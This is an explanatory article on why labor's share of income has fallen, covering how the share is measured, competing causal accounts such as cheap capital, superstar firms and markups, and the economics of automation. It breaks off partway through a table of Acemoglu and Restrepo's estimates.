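# The declining labor share and what automation and AI may do to it

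## What is labor's share of income, and has it really fallen?

The labor share is the fraction of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest, the capital share, includes profits, interest, rent and depreciation, which is the value that buildings, machines and software lose as they wear out or become obsolete. Economists calculate both shares for countries, industries and single firms. In the United States the labor share has fallen gradually since the Second World War and faster since about 2000, and official measures reached record lows in 2026. Most other large economies show declines too, though economists disagree about how much of the fall is real and how much comes from the way statisticians divide income between labor and capital.

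For a long time, labor's share of income looked constant. John Maynard Keynes noticed in 1939 that it had barely moved in Britain or the United States since the 1910s, and called this "a bit of a miracle". In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor listed its stability among the basic facts that a theory of growth has to explain. Karabarbounis (2023) explains in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* that a constant share fits an economy where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor equals one. This elasticity measures how strongly firms shift between the two when their relative cost changes. At a value of one, if capital becomes 10 percent cheaper, firms use about 10 percent more of it per worker, and the split of income does not change. Robert Solow doubted that the share was really constant, writing in 1958 that the constancy "may be an optical illusion".

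### How the definition changes the number

In the US national accounts for 2019, as Karabarbounis sets them out, the same compensation gives a labor share between 53 and 63 percent, depending on the denominator. Employers paid $11,448 billion in compensation that year, which was 53 percent of the gross domestic product (GDP) of $21,521 billion. But GDP includes two items that don't clearly belong to either labor or capital. One is proprietors' income, the earnings of unincorporated business owners, which was $1,554 billion. The other is taxes on production, such as sales taxes, property taxes and import duties, which came to $1,480 billion after subtracting subsidies. Excluding both items from the denominator raises the labor share to 62 percent. Dividing compensation by net national income, which excludes depreciation, gives 63 percent.

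Proprietors' income is the harder of the two items. Karabarbounis uses the example of an Uber driver, who earns something for the hours at the wheel and something for the use of the car, while the tax authority sees only a single sum. Statisticians have two reasonable ways to split it. They can assume that proprietors' income divides between labor and capital in the same proportion as everyone else's (the "same share" method):

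labor share = employee compensation ÷ (GDP − net production taxes − proprietors' income)

Or they can assume that proprietors earn the same hourly wage as employees (the "same wage" method), and scale up employees' pay to cover the extra hours:

labor share = [employee compensation ÷ (GDP − net production taxes)] × (1 + proprietors' hours ÷ employees' hours)

The choice between these methods makes a large difference to the long-run trend.

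### The latest readings

Most news stories use the number from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which applies a version of the same-wage method. This number covers only nonfarm business, about three-quarters of GDP, so it leaves out government and the housing that homeowners in effect rent to themselves. The BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports the lowest value since the series began in 1947. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives 63.9 percent for the first quarter of 2000 and 53.7 percent for the first quarter of 2026, though it mistakenly calls the series a share of GDP. Rogelberg's *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* (2026) reports an earlier record low of 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025. S&P Global (2026) calculates averages of 62.4 percent for the 1980s, 61.7 percent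 for the 1990s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020.

The decline continued in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) puts the share 1.6 percent (not percentage points) below its level a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026), a companion series that includes farms, fell at an annual rate of 2.9 percent between the second and third quarters. If the nonfarm share fell at the same rate, it was about 52.4 percent in the third quarter. That estimate may well change, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) has since raised third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent.

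A second measure divides employee compensation by gross domestic income, the sum of all income earned in producing GDP. It was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure covers the whole economy and leaves out the labor income of the self-employed, so its level can't be compared with the BLS figure. The nearest equivalent in the 2019 accounts is the 53 percent above. Pay can grow while its share falls if total income grows faster, and inflation-adjusted gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent in the same quarter.

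### The long-run decline

Karabarbounis builds six measures of the US labor share from 1929 to 2022 and estimates the trend in each using several statistical methods. All six fall after World War II.

| Measure | Change in trend, 1946–2022 (percentage points) | Change per decade, 1996–2022 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, same share | −6.5 | −1.8 |
| Whole economy, same wage | −9.3 | −2.3 |
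| Excluding housing | −4.5 | −2.0 |
| Excluding government | −8.4 | −2.0 |
| Adding a return on government assets | −5.1 | −2.3 |
| Corporations only | −7.2 | −3.3 |
| Median | −6.9 | −2.2 |

The size of the decline depends on the starting date. The median decline since 1929 is 5.4 points. The measures disagree even about the direction of change before 1945, but they agree much more about recent decades. The median fall was 0.3 points per decade between 1946 and 1970, 1.1 between 1971 and 1995, and 2.2 after that. The corporate share hardly moved until the mid-1990s. The share steadied in the 2010s and then fell again after the pandemic, to 1.6 points below its earlier level according to Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

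Abroad, Karabarbounis finds that labor's share fell in 13 of the 16 largest economies, including China, India, Japan, Germany and Mexico. The exceptions are Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom. Only 27 countries, which produce half of world output, have data back to 1980, and their GDP-weighted average fell about 6 percentage points by 2019. In a larger sample that starts in 1995 and covers 57 countries and 85 percent of world output, the weighted average fell 2.6 points. The labor share rose in at least a quarter of those 57 countries.

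### The pay of the self-employed

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, traced about a third of the fall in the headline BLS series to its treatment of the self-employed. The same-wage method credits a proprietor with an employee's hourly wage and counts the rest of the proprietor's earnings as capital income. If proprietors' earnings grow faster than employees' wages, all of the difference is counted as capital income, even when it pays for the owner's work.

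Karabarbounis's figures give a similar estimate by a different method. His same-wage series follows the BLS series closely (the correlation is 0.96) and falls 9.3 points after 1946, while his same-share series falls 6.5. The difference is 30 percent of the same-wage decline. He prefers the same-share method because a business has no reason to change its mix of labor and capital just because its legal form is different. The choice matters less for the period since 1996, when the same-share decline is about a fifth smaller than the same-wage decline.

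Many researchers avoid the problem by studying only corporations, for which the accounts record no proprietors' income. This creates another problem, because American business owners can choose whether to incorporate and how to label the money they take out of the corporation.

### Owners who relabel their pay

The choice depends on tax. An ordinary American company, a C corporation, pays corporate income tax, and its shareholders then pay tax on their dividends. Pass-through businesses, which include partnerships and S corporations (companies that elect this tax treatment), don't pay corporate income tax, and their profits count as the owners' personal income. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut personal tax rates and raised the burden on C corporations, and pass-throughs have multiplied since.

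Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, estimated how this affected the statistics. In 2017 a C corporation's owner-manager in the top tax bracket saved 7.1 cents on the dollar by taking income as wages rather than profit, while an S corporation's owner-manager saved 3.8 cents by taking it as profit. To see whether owners respond, they followed 183,000 firms that switched from C to S status between 2000 and 2012. In the year of the switch, labor payments dropped by 2.29 percent of sales and profits rose to match. A firm's technology is unlikely to change in the same year as its tax status, so owners were probably relabeling wages as profit. The effect is smaller at larger firms and disappears among those with sales above $100 million.

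The relabeled pay equals 1.22 percent of all S corporation sales, after allowing for smaller effects at larger firms. Counting it as labor income raises the 2017 corporate labor share by 0.89 points. Adjusting for the shift to partnerships adds another 0.79 points. Law firms, consultancies and hedge funds, which spend heavily on people and little on equipment, increasingly operate as partnerships, which the national accounts exclude from the corporate sector. Their absence lowers the corporate labor share even if nobody's pay has changed.

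The measured corporate labor share fell from 62.9 percent in 1978 to 57.9 percent in 2017, and the two adjustments together eliminate about a third of that decline. The remaining decline all happened after the early 2000s. The size of the correction can't be applied directly to the BLS series, which also covers partnerships, but that series can miss labor income in a similar way. The same-wage method counts only an employee's hourly wage as a partner's labor income, so when a law firm that paid its owners high salaries becomes a partnership, much of their pay is counted as capital income.

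### Depreciation and housing

Depreciation made up 16 percent of GDP in 2019, and its share has grown as firms have moved from long-lived assets toward computers and software, which they replace often. This growth automatically lowers labor's share of gross income. Some economists therefore subtract depreciation first, because households can't consume it. Karabarbounis argues for keeping it in, because replacing worn-out equipment uses real resources and because statistical agencies have to impute depreciation, which makes net income less reliable. His case is good for questions about technology, but the net measure seems better for questions about who can afford what, even with its errors.

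Housing also complicates the measure, because nearly all the income it generates counts as capital income, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, found that the rise in capital's net share in rich countries since 1948 came entirely from housing. This would mean that the rise reflects scarce homes and expensive land, and has little to do with employers and machines.

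Excluding housing reduces the postwar decline in the US labor share from 6.5 percentage points to 4.5, but that difference arose before 1996. Housing cannot explain the decline this century, because since 1996 the share excluding housing has fallen slightly faster than the share including it. The BLS and corporate series, which leave out owner-occupied homes, have fallen faster still.

Differences in how countries account for housing and self-employment may explain much of the decline outside the United States. In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share*, Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) pointed out that many countries include dwellings and self-employed people in the corporate sector, while the United States excludes them. After harmonizing the data, they found little decline in most other advanced economies. Karabarbounis objects to compositional explanations in general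 because so many different countries are unlikely to have gone through the same shift at once. His objection is weaker for housing than for most other compositional explanations, because Rognlie found a common shift in housing among rich countries. It is stronger for China, India, Mexico and Thailand, where the labor share also fell.

### Software and research as investment

The largest correction comes from *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, in which Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) found that a change in accounting rules accounts for the entire US decline. US statisticians once treated a company's spending on software and research as a running cost, like electricity. They now treat it as investment, and have revised the historical accounts to match. Suppose a firm pays $60 in wages and has value added of $100 after subtracting all its purchases, including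 $10 of software. Under the old rule, its labor share is 60 percent. Under the new rule, the software is no longer subtracted, so value added rises to $110. The extra $10 counts as capital income, and the labor share drops to just under 55 percent. As spending on software and research grows, the measured labor share falls.

Economists agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the extra $10 is income for the owners. Karabarbounis thinks it is, because software and research bring returns in later years and the owners collect them. He gives an example to show the problem with subtracting all investment from output. An economy produces $100, pays workers $60 and invests $20, so the labor share is 60 percent of output, or 75 percent of what remains after investment. If companies then pay out $10 more in dividends and invest $10 less, labor's share of what remains falls to 67 percent,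 although workers earn the same and production has not changed.

This answers the broad version of the correction better than the narrow one. Software and research are hard to value, and early records of them are poor, so some of the trend may reflect better counting. But a company that builds a valuable program owns an asset, and a measure that treats the program as used up within the year understates what its owners have gained. Koh and colleagues have shown that the decline appears in the accounts as growth in intangible capital, which does not mean that the decline is unreal.

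### The argument over the 2026 lows

The record lows set off a public dispute. In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, Trelysa Long (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that the alarm is unfounded. She compared how fast each kind of income grew between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026. Wages and salaries rose 68 percent. Rental income rose 92 percent, much of which she credits to ordinary homeowners, and taxes on production and imports rose 87 percent. After-tax corporate profits rose 113 percent, but companies kept most of the increase for reinvestment. Dividends and interest payments rose 52 percent, less than wages.

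These figures are consistent with the decline, since they also show profits growing much faster than pay. The argument about retained earnings is the weakest part, because shareholders own the profits a company keeps and can expect to benefit through a higher share price. Karabarbounis makes the same point about investment. Homeowners' rental income is not included in the BLS series, so it cannot have pushed that series to a record low.

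Long's argument about taxes is stronger. Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* makes the same point about tariffs: each dollar of tariff revenue lowers labor's measured share, but the money goes to the government, not to owners of capital. Without taxes and depreciation, private income in the second quarter of 2026 was about $23.7 trillion, and labor's share of it was within its historical range, though a share can fall a long way and stay within its range. Haver Analytics removes only production taxes from the nonfarm business series. By that measure, the share fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022 and did not decline further through the first quarter of 2026, but the data end before the second quarter's sharp drop.

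Other economists accept part of the correction but are not reassured by it. In a 2026 post, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who co-wrote the pass-through study, again attributed about a third of the corporate decline to relabeling and reorganization. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, cites their estimate in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* and argues that the remaining two-thirds should worry people. Before 2000, low unemployment usually gave workers the leverage to win a larger share of income, but this time the share fell while unemployment was low. He adds that relabeled pay goes mostly to people at the top of the income distribution, so counting it as labor income would do nothing for the typical worker. The labor share reflects average pay, so very high salaries can hold it up while most workers fall behind.

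### How much of the decline survives

The "thirds" cannot be added together because they apply to different series. For the United States since 1946, correcting for the pay of the self-employed and then removing housing reduces the fall from 9.3 points to 4.5. For corporations between 1978 and 2017, the pass-through correction reduces it from 5 points to about 3.4. So roughly half to two-thirds of the measured decline remains after these corrections, most of it from after 2000. The decline disappears only if the rule on software and research is reversed, which means treating lasting assets as if firms used them up at once.

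Industry data also suggest that the decline is real. Karabarbounis compares 1987–2003 with 2005–2021 and finds that the labor share fell in 16 of 20 US industries, including by about 12 percentage points in manufacturing, 14 in wholesale trade and 5 in health care. These figures use the same-wage method and probably overstate the fall somewhat. But almost all of the aggregate decline occurred within industries, whereas a growing housing sector or a shrinking government would have appeared as a shift between them.

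The evidence for a decline is weaker for rich countries outside the United States, where the result depends heavily on how one treats housing. It is also weaker for the years since 2022. That drop is too recent for anyone to have applied the full set of corrections, and tariff revenue is currently lowering the headline figures.

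## What caused the decline?

Economists have blamed cheaper machines, dominant firms, higher markups, imports and weaker unions, among other things. Karabarbounis sorts the explanations with a formula, which he derives from the choices of a profit-maximizing firm:

labor share = (1 ÷ μθ) × [1 − α^σ × (A ÷ μR)^(σ−1)]

| Symbol | Meaning | The labor share falls when |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Product markup: the price divided by the cost of making one more unit | it rises |
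| θ | Employers' power over wages: what one more worker earns for the firm, divided by the wage | it rises |
| α | Capital's weight in production | it rises |
| A | Productivity of capital | it rises, if σ is above one |
| R | Cost of using capital, relative to the price of the product | it falls, if σ is above one |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor | depends on A and R |

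The wage does not appear in the formula. If workers everywhere become more productive, wages rise proportionally over the long run and the split of income stays the same. Any explanation of the decline must therefore involve a change in one of the quantities in the table. Automation raises α, which lowers the labor share whatever the elasticity.

Changes in the productivity of capital, A, are hard to test as a cause of the decline because nobody can measure A directly. The same decline could result from a rise in A with an elasticity above one or a fall in A with an elasticity below one. The cost of capital is easier to track.

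### Cheaper capital goods

Machines and computers have become much cheaper relative to other goods. In the United States, the quality-adjusted price of computers and electronics fell 52 percent between 2001 and 2021, while food prices rose 59 percent. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013) tested whether cheaper capital goods led firms to replace enough workers to lower the labor share.

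"The Global Decline of the Labor Share" uses national accounts for 59 countries between 1975 and 2012, some of them from printed volumes, and focuses on corporations. The global corporate labor share fell from about 64 percent to 59 percent. Over roughly the same period, the price of investment goods, such as equipment and buildings, fell by about 25 percent relative to the price of consumption goods.

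A lower purchase price makes capital cheaper to use. The two economists assume that owners require a return of 10 percent a year and that a machine loses 10 percent of its value each year. A $1,000 machine then has to earn $200 a year. If its price drops to $750, it has to earn only $150. As long as these two rates stay the same, the cost of using capital falls by the same percentage as its price.

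Two worldwide trends that both point downward would prove little, since many other things changed after 1980. Karabarbounis and Neiman therefore compared countries with one another. They calculated the long-run trend in prices and in the labor share for each country and fitted this line:

(labor share ÷ capital share) × % change in labor share = constant + (σ − 1) × % change in investment price

The constant captures changes common to all countries, so only differences between countries affect the slope. Countries with larger price declines also had larger declines in the labor share. The slope in the preferred estimate was 0.25, which gives an elasticity of 1.25. Other combinations of data gave elasticities from 1.17 to 1.49. If prices and labor shares had fallen everywhere but the sizes of the two declines were unrelated, the slope would have been zero and the elasticity would have been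 one.

The formula converts this elasticity into a change in the labor share. Suppose there are no markups and capital starts with 35 percent of income. A 25 percent fall in R then multiplies capital's share by (1 ÷ 0.75)^(σ−1). With an elasticity of 1.25, that factor is 1.075, so capital's share rises to 37.6 percent and the labor share falls by 2.6 points, about half of the global decline. With an elasticity of 0.8, the factor is 0.944, and the labor share rises by about 2 points.

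So the explanation fails if the elasticity is below one, and even above one the size of the effect is uncertain. The 90 percent confidence interval for the preferred estimate runs from 1.11 to 1.38. In the same example, the labor share falls by 1.1 points at the low end of that range and 4 points at the high end.

Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate of the elasticity hardly changed when they allowed for markups, the productivity of capital and the skills of the workforce. When they used labor shares for whole economies instead of corporations, however, the relationship with investment prices was no longer statistically significant. They have a good reason to prefer the corporate data, which avoid the problem of self-employment income, but the result still depends on that choice.

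### Is the elasticity above one?

Most other estimates of the elasticity are below one. Robert Chirinko surveyed earlier estimates in 2008 and put them at around 0.5. Oberfield and Raval (2021) studied how the mix of labor and capital in individual plants varies with local wages. If firms could easily replace workers with machines, plants in high-wage areas would spend much less on labor relative to capital. The mix varied little enough to imply an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. At those values, cheaper capital should have raised the labor share.

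Karabarbounis first replies that wages are a poor basis for the estimate. Wages tend to be high where workers are productive, and productivity itself changes how much labor a plant needs, so the comparison mixes the effect of wages with the effect of productivity.

His second reply is that an economy can substitute capital for labor even when no firm in it can. Suppose an industry has two competing firms, one that uses only workers and one that uses only machines, and neither can change its method. When machines improve, the second firm lowers its price and takes customers from the first, so labor's share of the industry's income falls. The elasticity of substitution is zero within each firm but effectively above one for the industry as a whole.

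The example shows that estimates from individual plants cannot establish whether the elasticity for the whole economy is above one. When Oberfield and Raval calculated the elasticity for US manufacturing as a whole, allowing for shifts of production between plants, it was still below one.

*The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022) raises further doubts, although Oberfield is not a neutral judge of his own estimates. Investment goods also became cheaper, though more slowly, between the 1950s and the 1970s, when the labor share was stable. Countries that opened up to trade could import cheaper equipment, but trade may also have changed their demand for labor in other ways. Glover and Short (2020) found that the link between investment prices and labor shares disappears if one selects the data differently or includes changes in interest rates in the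 cost of capital.

The claim that cheaper capital explains half the decline is fragile. It depends on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor that most other methods don't produce, and the relationship behind it is sensitive to the choice of data.

### Superstar firms

The labor share can also fall because sales shift to firms with lower labor shares. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) examined this possibility in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, using US Economic Census records since 1982. The records cover individual firms in manufacturing, retail, wholesale, services, finance, and utilities and transportation. Most earlier research used industry totals, which can't distinguish a change at every firm from a shift of sales between firms.

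A superstar firm is a highly productive firm with a large market share and a low labor share. In Autor and colleagues' model, a firm's labor share equals labor's weight in production divided by the firm's markup. A very productive firm charges less than its rivals, but its costs are lower by even more, so it can have a higher markup and therefore a lower labor share. Large firms may also have lower labor shares because some of their staff are overhead, such as head-office workers, whose numbers don't have to double when sales do.

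The census records fit this account. Sales became more concentrated in most industries, and the labor share fell furthest in those where concentration rose most. Most of the decline came from a shift of sales and value added toward firms with low labor shares, rather than from a fall in the average firm's labor share. This shift was largest in the industries that concentrated most. Autor and colleagues found similar patterns in other rich countries.

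For example, in an industry with two firms, one might pay 70 percent of its value added to workers and the other, a superstar, 40 percent. If the first firm produces 80 percent of the industry's value added, the industry's labor share is 64 percent. If the superstar grows until each firm produces half, the industry's labor share falls to 55 percent, even though neither firm has changed the share it pays to workers.

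This is consistent with Karabarbounis's finding that nearly all of the US decline took place within industries. His calculation treats each industry as a single unit, so a shift from one retailer to another counts as a change within retail.

Autor and colleagues also found in the firm records that payroll fell relative to sales too, and that the fall was linked to rising concentration. The disputed accounting change, which counts software and research as investment, cannot have produced that result because it does not affect payroll or sales.

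Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent give a somewhat different account of the decline in manufacturing. Between 1967 and 2012, the median plant's labor share rose, while production moved toward plants with low labor shares. But this shift alone doesn't explain the decline, because those plants' labor shares also fell as they grew. In the two-firm example, the superstar's own labor share would have dropped below 40 percent as it expanded.

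Autor and colleagues suggest that large firms gained ground because online price comparison and foreign competition made it easier for customers to switch to the best producer. New technology may also favor large firms. Walmart, for example, could spread the cost of its inventory and logistics systems over far more sales than a small competitor could. Weak antitrust enforcement seems less likely to be the main cause, because trends were similar in Europe, where regulators have been tougher, and because industries that became more concentrated had faster productivity growth.

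National concentration is also a poor measure of how much choice a customer has. When a national chain opens in a town that had one local shop, concentration can rise nationally while falling in the town. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in many US industries. Benkard and colleagues (2021) grouped products by what buyers regard as substitutes and found that concentration had fallen since 1994. The growth of superstar firms can therefore lower the labor share without any loss of competition. Economists have to look at markups and profits to find out whether firms have gained power over prices.

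### Markups and pure profits

A higher markup reduces workers' share of each sale. If the elasticity is one, labor's weight in production is 65 percent and employers have no power over wages, then raising the markup from zero to 10 percent lowers the labor share from 65 to 59 percent. The share that workers lose becomes pure profit, which is what remains after a firm pays its workers and covers the full cost of its capital, including the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

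Pure profit does not appear in company accounts, because most firms own their capital and pay no rent for it. In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, Barkai (2020) estimated that rent. He combined the returns on corporate debt and shares with a rate of depreciation and multiplied the result by the value of the capital stock. By this estimate, the cost of capital fell by 22 percent as a share of value added between 1984 and 2014, while the share of pure profits rose by 13.5 percentage points. An increase that large would require markups to rise from 2 to 19 percent.

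If Barkai is right, substitution toward cheap capital cannot be the main cause, because it would have raised capital's share of income. Karabarbounis and Neiman found a smaller role for markups, which they estimated rose about 6 percentage points worldwide. They attributed part of the decline to markups because capital's share had not generally risen enough to offset labor's loss.

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) produced a much larger figure in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. They used the accounts of publicly listed US companies and this relationship:

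markup = % increase in output from 1% more of an input ÷ that input's share of revenue

De Loecker and colleagues found that the markup, the percentage by which price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Nearly all of the increase was among the firms with the highest markups. The markup can be calculated from how much inputs raise output and what share of revenue they cost. Suppose that 1 percent more materials and production labor raises output by 0.85 percent. If those inputs cost 70 percent of revenue, price is about 1.21 times the cost of one more unit (0.85 divided by 0.70), a markup of 21 percent. If they cost 53 percent, the markup is about 60 percent.

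An increase in markups that large is hard to believe. With constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output, a markup of 60 percent means pure profits take 38 percent of income. Workers receive about 60 percent, which leaves almost nothing to pay for buildings, machines and computers. Large fixed costs could reconcile a high markup with a smaller profit share, but Karabarbounis sees little evidence that they have grown enough.

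Part of the estimated increase in markups probably comes from bookkeeping. The measure uses "cost of goods sold", and companies have moved spending from that category into marketing and administration. James Traina included these expenses and found a much smaller rise in markups. A change in technology can also look like market power. If large firms come to rely more on capital, their cost of goods sold falls relative to sales, which raises their estimated markups even if their actual markups stay the same.

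Barkai's estimate has a different weakness. It assumes that the income left after subtracting wages and the estimated cost of capital is profit. In *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2019), Karabarbounis and Neiman considered two other interpretations. The remaining income could be a return on capital that statisticians miss, such as a brand or a company's know-how, or it could reflect an error in the estimated return that investors require. They found none of the three interpretations fully satisfactory, but thought an error in the required return was closest to the truth.

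Barkai's estimate of how much profits have risen since 1984 depends on the history of interest rates. Real rates rose sharply around the end of the 1970s and then fell for decades. His method counts high rates as a high cost of capital, which lowers estimated profits, so a comparison that starts in 1984 starts near a low point for profits. Before rates jumped, the same method gives a higher profit share than the recent one. It is hard to think of a change in competition that would cut profits so abruptly and then restore them. Markups have probably risen, but by much less than the largest estimates.

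### Trade and bargaining power

Imports from low-wage countries could lower the labor share in rich countries by pushing out industries that employ many workers. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found that US industries with larger increases in import exposure had larger declines in the labor share. Autor and colleagues looked at competition from China and found no such relationship within manufacturing, although the exposed industries lost jobs. The labor share also fell in retail, wholesale and utilities, which face little foreign competition.

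The decline in poorer countries is also a problem for the standard trade explanation. If trade leads rich countries to specialize in capital-intensive industries, it should lead countries with abundant labor to specialize in labor-intensive ones, and their labor shares should rise. But the labor share also fell in China, India and Mexico. Trade may still have contributed by making imported equipment cheaper, though that effect belongs to the explanation based on the cost of capital.

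One explanation is that workers lost bargaining power as unions shrank. About a third of US private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s, compared with 6 percent in 2019. Henry Farber and colleagues found that states with higher union membership had higher labor shares, and used the legalization of union organizing in 1935 and wartime support for unions to argue that the link is causal. In Germany, the labor share fell faster after the Hartz reforms of the 2000s weakened workers' position. But the labor share also fell in Austria, Belgium and most of Scandinavia, where collective bargaining still covers most employees.

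Employers can also hold wages down when workers have few other jobs to choose from. There is good evidence that firms pay workers less than those workers add to revenue, and that mergers between local employers slow wage growth. But this power can explain a decline only if it has increased, and Grossman and Oberfield cite several studies in which the concentration of employers in local labor markets fell over recent decades. Bargaining power probably matters in particular countries and periods, but it is a weak explanation for a decline shared by countries with such different labor laws.

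### Why the estimates cannot be added up

Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute half of the global decline to cheaper capital goods. Barkai attributes most of the US decline to rising concentration. Glover and Short attribute 59 percent of the US decline since 1980 to an aging workforce, because older workers change jobs less often and so have less leverage over pay. Grossman and Oberfield estimate that the published explanations together account for three or four times the actual decline.

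Many of these explanations describe different effects of the same change. Cheaper computing, for example, lowers the cost of capital. It also weakens unions by making offshoring easier, and it raises concentration and markups if large firms benefit most. If one researcher measures the effect through equipment prices, another through markups and a third through union membership, adding their results counts the same change three times. Grossman and Oberfield suggest that technology and market power may both have caused the decline.

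Comparisons between industries or firms can also exaggerate an effect on the whole economy. Suppose technology raises workers' productivity in every industry, but faster in some than in others, and the elasticity is below one. At a given wage, the labor share falls most in the industries with the fastest progress. A researcher who compares industries will conclude that progress lowers the labor share. But higher productivity also raises wages across the economy, which in the long run raises the labor share enough to cancel the fall. The comparison misses this increase because the increase affects all industries at once. The problem is less serious in comparisons between countries, where wages can adjust separately.

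Some explanations also rest on assumptions that cannot hold in the same economy at the same time. Cheaper capital lowers the labor share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one. In one common account of unions, they raise wages but employers decide how many people to hire. Under that account, the decline of unions lowers the labor share only if the elasticity is below one. Otherwise, employers would have responded to higher union wages by cutting enough jobs to keep labor's share from rising.

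Finally, researchers set out to explain a decline, so they had more reason to study causes that lower the labor share than causes that raise it. If some forces raised the share during the same decades, the downward forces must add up to more than the measured decline. Estimates that total more than 100 percent of the decline would then be partly correct, but nobody has measured the upward forces well enough to say how much of the excess they explain.

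## How does automation change labor's share and wages?

Automation can lower the labor share even if the elasticity of substitution is below one, because it changes which tasks machines can do. Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model around this idea in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) and applied it to postwar America in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019).

### A model built from tasks

Making a product takes many tasks. For a shirt these include design, spinning, weaving, accounting and shipping, and a firm assigns each one to workers or to machines. The model numbers the tasks from N − 1 to N, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage over machines. Machines do every task up to a point I, and workers do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution is one, every task takes an equal part of total spending, so the labor share is just the fraction of tasks that workers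 do:

labor share = N − I

| | All tasks | Machines do | Workers do | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (N = 1, I = 0.40) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 1 | 60% |
| After automation (I = 0.45) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 1 | 55% |
| After new tasks appear (N = 1.05) | 0.05 to 1.05 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 1.05 | 60% |

The drop from 60 to 55 percent is the displacement effect, and the recovery is the reinstatement effect, which comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. The range of tasks always has a length of one, so new tasks push the oldest ones out of production. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019) gives the example of the internet, which probably reduced demand for corporate librarians but created jobs for web designers and search engine optimizers.

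Automation also has a productivity effect. Firms automate to cut costs, and lower costs raise output, which increases the demand for labor in the tasks workers still do. This effect raises total pay but doesn't change how income is divided.

American farming shows the effects working together. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced manual work, the labor share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent. But total demand for labor grew as production moved toward industry, where labor's share was much higher. New factory and clerical jobs helped raise the industrial labor share from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890.

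A better version of an existing machine has a different effect from automation, because it takes no tasks away from workers. In the general version of the model,

labor share = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − Γ) ÷ Γ) × (machine cost ÷ labor cost)^(1−σ)]

where Γ is the weight of workers' tasks in production, σ is the elasticity, and both costs are per unit of work done. Suppose Γ is 0.60, the two costs are equal and σ is 0.8. If every machine becomes twice as productive, the machine cost halves and, at unchanged wages, the labor share rises from 60 to 63 percent. Automating enough tasks to lower Γ to 0.55 reduces it to 55 percent.

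Restrepo (2023) shows in *Automation* that automation lowers the labor share of the firm that adopts it, whatever the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If that elasticity is below one, the automated tasks make up a smaller part of the firm's costs once they become cheaper, which offsets some of labor's loss but never all of it. The effect on the whole economy is less certain because automation also changes wages and moves production between industries.

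The 2018 paper describes a force that could keep labor's share stable over the long run. Automation makes it cheaper to produce with labor, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent new tasks for people. The share can stabilize this way unless capital becomes so cheap relative to labor that firms automate everything.

### When wages fall

The average wage can rise while the labor share falls, because

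average wage = labor share × output per worker

If labor's share of income drops from 60 to 55 percent and the workforce stays the same, output has to rise by more than 9.1 percent for the average wage to rise. A 20 percent gain in output raises the wage by 10 percent, while a 3 percent gain cuts it by about 6 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that brings small gains like the latter, replacing workers without saving much money. Their example is automated customer service.

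Reaching the 9.1 percent threshold requires machines that are much cheaper than labor. With an elasticity of one and a fixed stock of capital, the proportional gain in output is roughly the fraction of tasks automated times the natural logarithm of labor's cost divided by the machine's cost. If machines take over 5 percent of tasks at half the cost, output rises by about 3 percent. For output to rise by 9.1 percent, they would have to do those tasks at roughly a sixth of the cost. The outlook for wages improves over time because automation raises the return on capital, which attracts investment, and more capital per worker raises wages.

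Automation saves more where labor is expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation seems to have gone better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where production workers are scarce, than for those in the United States. Even when the average wage rises, pay can fall for the workers whose tasks are automated. Restrepo finds that this can happen if they can't move into other tasks and the savings are modest.

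### Displacement and new tasks since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate the size of these effects. They separated the growth of total private-sector pay per capita into parts.

| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in pay per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
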